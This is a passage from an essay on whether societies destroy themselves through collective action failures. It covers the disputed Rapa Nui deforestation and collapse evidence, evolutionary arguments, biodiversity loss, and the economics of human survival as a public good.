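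Cases such as the overhunting of bison are poor evidence of what people do when their own lives are at stake. A hunter who expected to die with the last bison would not have shot it for a $3 hide. The cases are not very reassuring either, because the hunters survived by turning to something else.

Some societies have ruined the land that fed them. In ancient Mesopotamia, irrigation slowly built up salt in the soil, and by about 1200 AD people occupied perhaps 5 or 6 per cent of the area they had once used. Brander and Taylor also cite the Maya, whose cities declined as forests disappeared and soils eroded, though drought probably contributed. But several million Maya are alive today, and people in both regions could move elsewhere. Since humanity as a whole has nowhere else to go, a society that could not leave its land would be a closer comparison.

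### Rapa Nui as a ruined commons

The usual example is Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, which lies more than 1,900 kilometres from the nearest inhabited island. Its people carved giant stone statues that would have been hard to move without timber. Yet Dutch crews who arrived in 1722 found about 3,000 people and no large trees. The geographer Jared Diamond popularized the explanation that the islanders had cut down their forest and then starved, fought and turned to cannibalism. He called them the clearest example of "a society that destroyed itself by overexploiting its own resources", a claim that *The Human Transformation of Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Pacific Ocean)* (Hunt and Lipo, 2013) quotes and disputes.

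Brander and Taylor, the second of whom later studied the bison, turned this story into a model. They took the standard open-access resource and let the number of users grow or shrink with the food supply. If *S* is the island's stock of forest and soil and *L* is its population, the two change at these rates:

forest and soil: *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) − *aLS*

people: *L*(*eS* − *m*).

Here *a* is the share of the stock that one person uses up, *m* is the rate at which the population would shrink without the resource, and *e* is the effect of a larger stock on population growth. Time is measured in decades. In Brander and Taylor's estimates, *K* is 12,000, *r* is 0.04, *a* is 0.000004, *e* is 0.000016 and *m* is 0.1. The population therefore grows when *S* is above *m*/*e*, which is 6,250, and shrinks when *S* is below it.

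Even this pessimistic model predicts a collapse rather than an extinction. Forty settlers arrive around AD 400, and after 900 years they have about 10,000 descendants. By then the stock is down to 6,250 units. People use up 250 units a decade, but only about 120 grow back, so food becomes scarcer and the population starts to fall. About 3,800 people are left in 1722. If nobody had disturbed the island after that, the population would eventually have settled at around 4,800.

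The collapse depends on the trees growing slowly. Brander and Taylor identify the island's main tree as a Chilean palm that takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, whereas the common large palms elsewhere in Polynesia take seven to ten. When they raised the growth rate, *r*, from 0.04 to 0.35, the human population rose to about 42,000 and stayed there. This could explain why the other large islands of Polynesia did not collapse.

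They also apply the model to 12 "mystery islands" that Polynesians settled but that were empty when Europeans arrived. Most of these islands were small. In the model, if *K* is below 6,250, the population shrinks even while the forest is untouched. Settlers on such an island would have died out or left however well they managed it, so their disappearance would not be a collective action failure.

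Rivalry may not have been the main problem on Rapa Nui either. At a growth rate of 4 per cent a decade, or about 0.4 per cent a year, a chief who owned the whole forest would have gained very little by leaving the palms to grow, and clearing them made room for gardens. Few islanders would have lived long enough to eat the fruit of a palm they had planted. Unless the chief cared a great deal about later generations, the forest probably fails the single-owner test.

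The model's dates have also turned out to be wrong. Hunt and Lipo put the first settlement at about 1200 and the loss of the forest between about 1250 and 1650. If the 40 settlers arrive in 1200, the same equations give about 3,700 people in 1722, which is close to the Dutch estimate. But almost nine tenths of the forest and soil still remain. In the model, so few people could not have destroyed the forest nearly as fast as it actually disappeared.

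Rats may explain the difference. The settlers brought Polynesian rats with them, and most of the palm nuts archaeologists have found on the island have tooth marks. In *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (2025), Hunt and Lipo calculate that the rats could have numbered 11.2 million within 47 years and could have stopped the palms from regenerating by eating 95 per cent of the seeds. On the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu, lowland palm forests had nearly vanished before the first local fires.

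Critics such as Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork think rats did very little damage to the forest compared with people. Hunt and Lipo accept that people burned and cleared much of it, so the two sides disagree about how much damage the rats added. To the extent that rats stopped the trees from growing back, an agreement among woodcutters could not have saved the forest.

Brander and Taylor suggested that the islanders may not have noticed the loss of forest, because it shrank by no more than 5 per cent in a typical lifetime of about 30 years. On the newer dates, an average of 7.5 per cent of the original forest disappeared in that time, and the last generations would have seen most of the remaining trees go. Ignorance is therefore a weaker explanation than it seemed in 1998.

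### No sign of a population collapse before 1722

A more basic problem with Diamond's account is that the island's population does not seem to have collapsed before Europeans arrived. The best evidence comes from Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*. They analysed DNA from 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to France in the 1870s and 1930s. Geneticists can detect a disaster that only a few people survived many generations later, because the survivors' descendants inherit DNA from a small number of ancestors.

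The DNA indicated that the number of breeding people had been lowest some 800 years before the 15 islanders were born and had then risen steadily. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues also simulated histories in which the population suddenly fell to between 10 and 50 per cent of its former size. None of these matched the real DNA, and the best match was a simulated history with no fall.

In the usual collapse story, the population fell from about 15,000 to between 1,500 and 3,000 in the 1600s. The study is strong evidence against a collapse of that size, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The steady rise in population also contradicts Brander and Taylor's model, in which the population falls by more than half before 1722, although the simulations tested sudden falls rather than a gradual decline.

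Archaeologists have reached similar conclusions with weaker evidence. In *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021), DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues combined 201 radiocarbon dates from the island, assuming that a larger population leaves more material to date. They found that the population grew steadily until Europeans arrived. Mauricio Lima and colleagues had used such dates to argue that it fell between 1430 and 1550 and again between 1640 and 1700 because of deforestation and drought. DiNapoli and colleagues reply that converting radiocarbon measurements into calendar dates can produce false peaks and dips. They admit that their own sample is too small to show whether deforestation or drought slowed the population's growth.

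Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, surveyed the rock gardens where islanders grew sweet potatoes. The gardens could support only a few thousand people, according to the University of Arizona's *Study challenges popular idea that Easter Islanders committed 'ecocide'*. If so, the population never reached 15,000, and there was no large population to collapse. Hunt and Lipo co-authored both this survey and the radiocarbon study, so the genetic evidence is valuable partly because it comes from a separate team.

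Rapa Nui's population collapsed after Europeans arrived. They brought new diseases, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped about a third of the islanders in the 1860s, and a smallpox outbreak then reduced the population to about 110. Hunt and Lipo conclude in *Revisiting Rapa Nui (Easter Island) "Ecocide"* (2009) that the deforestation and the population collapse had different causes and happened at different times.

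Losing the forest did harm the islanders. They ran out of wood for ocean-going canoes, which cut them off from other islands. The native land birds died out, and few of the 25 species of seabird remain. But the islanders' gardens kept them fed, and the Dutch commander called the island "exceedingly fruitful" in 1722. Like the bison hunters, they destroyed other species and survived by using something else.

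A society could still meet the fate Diamond described. Taylor, in *Environmental crises past present and future*, added a tipping point to the Easter Island model, beyond which the resource and the people both die out instead of stabilizing. Better management keeps the island further from that point. Rapa Nui does not seem to be a real example of such a collapse.

### The idea of a doomed species

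The details of one island may not matter much if people destroy their surroundings because of how they evolved. In *Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action*, Varella, Novaes and colleagues (2025) reject both the belief that humans are a "biologically doomed species" and the opposite belief that people who live traditionally are natural conservationists.

There is plenty of evidence that people overuse nature even without modern capitalism. Varella and colleagues cite an estimate that, about 1.8 million years ago, early human relatives made several elephant-like species die out five times as fast as before. The Piro of the Peruvian Amazon hunt whatever gives them the most meat for their effort, even if the species is vulnerable. On the other hand, at least 36 per cent of the world's remaining preserved forests are on Indigenous peoples' land.

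Circumstances seem to explain this mixture better than a fixed human nature does. In a study of 186 societies that Varella and colleagues cite, those that did little damage mostly had small populations, simple tools and no markets to sell to. Reverence for nature made no clear difference. This is awkward for people who admire traditional conservation, but it also counts against the idea that our species is doomed, because the same human nature can lead to very different results.

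Evolution also gave people dispositions that support cooperation. People help relatives, return favours, protect their reputations and respond to social pressure, probably because our ancestors could not survive without the support of a group. Ostrom's villagers relied on these dispositions when they watched their neighbours and fined cheats. Even competition for status can help if people start to admire electric cars more than cars with large engines.

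Varella and colleagues compare living sustainably to flying, which people also did not evolve to do. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that sustainability is impossible, but it does not show that people will achieve it. Their review reports that campaigns and similar measures have had small effects, and a synthesis of 430 studies found that these measures increased sustainable behaviour by 2 to 7 per cent. Varella and colleagues expect more from changes in prices, infrastructure and institutions, but these changes themselves require people to cooperate.

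A selfish or short-sighted nature could lead to evolutionary suicide only if people who had it kept having more surviving children than others. It is not clear that any of the behaviour now endangering people has this effect. Brander and Taylor note, for example, that people in rich modern societies have fewer children as their incomes rise, so those who consume the most do not necessarily leave the most descendants.

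Selection is also slow in humans. A trait that gives its bearers 1 per cent more children in each generation would need about 460 generations, or some 13,000 years, to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half. Laws and technologies can greatly increase or reduce the danger to people within a few decades. The laboratory bacteria that died out after cheats took over are therefore a poor model for the dangers humanity faces in this century.

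### Whether losing species endangers people

Extinctions might also kill people more directly, because people depend on other species for food, clean water and much else. In *Circling the drain*, Dirzo, Ceballos and Ehrlich (2022) argue that the loss of biodiversity threatens civilization and perhaps humanity. Ceballos and Ehrlich (2023) wrote that the loss of whole genera was "destroying the conditions that make human life possible".

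Wiens and Saban wrote their study of extinct genera partly as a reply to Ceballos and Ehrlich. They found that 102 genera had died out since 1500, less than half a per cent of the 22,760 that the Red List covers. Three quarters of them lived only on islands. Losing a bird from one remote island is sad but unlikely to affect harvests on other continents. Wiens and Saban also point out that Ceballos and Ehrlich gave no evidence connecting these losses to a collapse of civilization.

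The count has a large gap, because assessors have looked at only 2,532 of about 89,000 insect genera. If the unassessed genera have gone extinct at the same rate, the list is missing about 139 extinct insect genera, more than the total number of genera now on it. Even then, fewer than one insect genus in 500 would have disappeared.

Dirzo and colleagues have a better argument, and counting extinct genera cannot refute it because they are mainly worried about the loss of populations. A bee species can vanish from a farming region, and stop pollinating the crops there, while surviving elsewhere. According to the figures they cite, wild animals once made up nearly all of the roughly 300 million tonnes of vertebrates on land. By 2015 the total had risen to 1,850 million tonnes, of which 76 per cent was domesticated animals, 23 per cent people and only 1 per cent wildlife.

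These figures imply that the weight of wildlife has fallen by about 94 per cent in 11,000 years. Over the same period, the human population grew from about 4 million to more than 7 billion. People have evidently been able to replace wild animals with farmed ones so far, but they might find it much harder to replace soil organisms or pollinating insects.

Dirzo and colleagues are right that humanity cannot survive without biodiversity, but this does not establish how much of it people could lose before they were in danger. They cite an estimate that floods would do an extra $82 billion of damage a year without mangroves along tropical coasts. That is a good reason to protect mangroves, but the extra damage would be less than 0.1 per cent of the world's yearly output.

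Past extinctions are therefore not evidence that humans are about to go extinct. They are not evidence that future losses will be harmless either, because most of the species lost so far lived on islands and few people depended on them. Wiens and Saban consider it morally wrong to drive a species to extinction, whether or not people suffer as a result, so they do not think the case for conservation depends on human survival.

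### Human survival as a public good

The argument about cooperation does not depend on the fossil record or on human nature being especially destructive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit analysed collective action failures under the name "each-we dilemmas". Protecting humanity from extinction can create such a dilemma because survival is a public good, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting and one person's survival does not reduce anyone else's.

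Suppose a $200 billion programme would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000, and each of 8 billion people values their own life at $1 million. The programme is worth $100 to each person, or $800 billion altogether, and costs only $25 per person. Everyone would be better off if everyone paid their share. But even India and China each have less than a fifth of the world's people, so either would get less than $160 billion of benefit if it paid the $200 billion alone.

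Most of the people with something to gain may not have been born yet. Nick Bostrom makes this point in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and Toby Ord develops it in *The Precipice* (2020). If another 100 generations of the same size could follow this one, together they would have 100 times as much at stake as we do, but they cannot help pay for the programme. For the same reason, Parfit thought that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people.

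A world government that served only the living would buy the $200 billion programme but refuse to pay $1 trillion for the same reduction in risk, even though later generations would consider that a bargain. This is the problem Gardiner describes in climate policy, except that extinction would also kill the people making the choice.

People accept small risks of death all the time, so they may risk extinction even though they could die too. Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries, and each can start a project that earns it $10 billion but adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of human extinction. At the same value per life, the added risk costs the world $80 billion, or $8 billion in each country. Every country gains $2 billion by going ahead, whatever the others do. If all ten go ahead, each ends up $70 billion worse off than if none had.

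The countries would probably never find out that they had made a mistake. The chance that nobody dies is 9,999 in 10,000, and each country would then be $10 billion richer and its government's decision would look sensible. Bostrom argues that people cannot rely on trial and error here, because an extinction leaves nobody to learn from it. They can learn from near misses and smaller disasters. But a long record of survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only observe a record in which they survived.

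The argument assumes that governments and companies care much more about their own gains than about harm to everyone else. They need not be selfish. Parfit imagined parents who can each save either their own child from some harm or another child from a slightly greater one. If they all save their own, all the children are worse off than if each parent had saved someone else's. Governments that put their own citizens first can produce the same result. People who care about humanity as a whole will do more than the argument predicts, but perhaps not much more. Ord notes that the treaty banning biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

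The argument also assumes that those who create a risk know roughly how large it is, which is doubtful. Ord estimates a one in six chance, roughly, of an existential catastrophe (which includes a permanent collapse of civilization) in the next hundred years. Other forecasters put the chance far lower, and there are no past human extinctions to check these figures against. If a government honestly believes that its project is safe, the failure is a mistake, like Canada's overestimates of the northern cod stock.

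Mistakes can be dangerous even among people who share a goal. Suppose ten well-meaning groups of scientists are considering the same experiment, one that would be disastrous, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently and any group can go ahead alone, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. As with the ports that inspect ships for rats, the least careful participant decides the outcome. But these groups have no conflict of interest, so they could largely solve the problem by comparing their evidence and accepting the majority's judgement.

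Even if all its assumptions hold, the public-good argument shows only that people will protect humanity less than they should, and that may still be enough protection. The ten countries' projects together raise the chance of extinction by just 1 in 10,000, although repeating them every year for a century would raise it by about 1 per cent. The countries also have advantages that the bison hunters lacked. There are only ten of them, they can negotiate, and a reliably enforced fine of just over $2 billion per project would give each country a reason not to go ahead.
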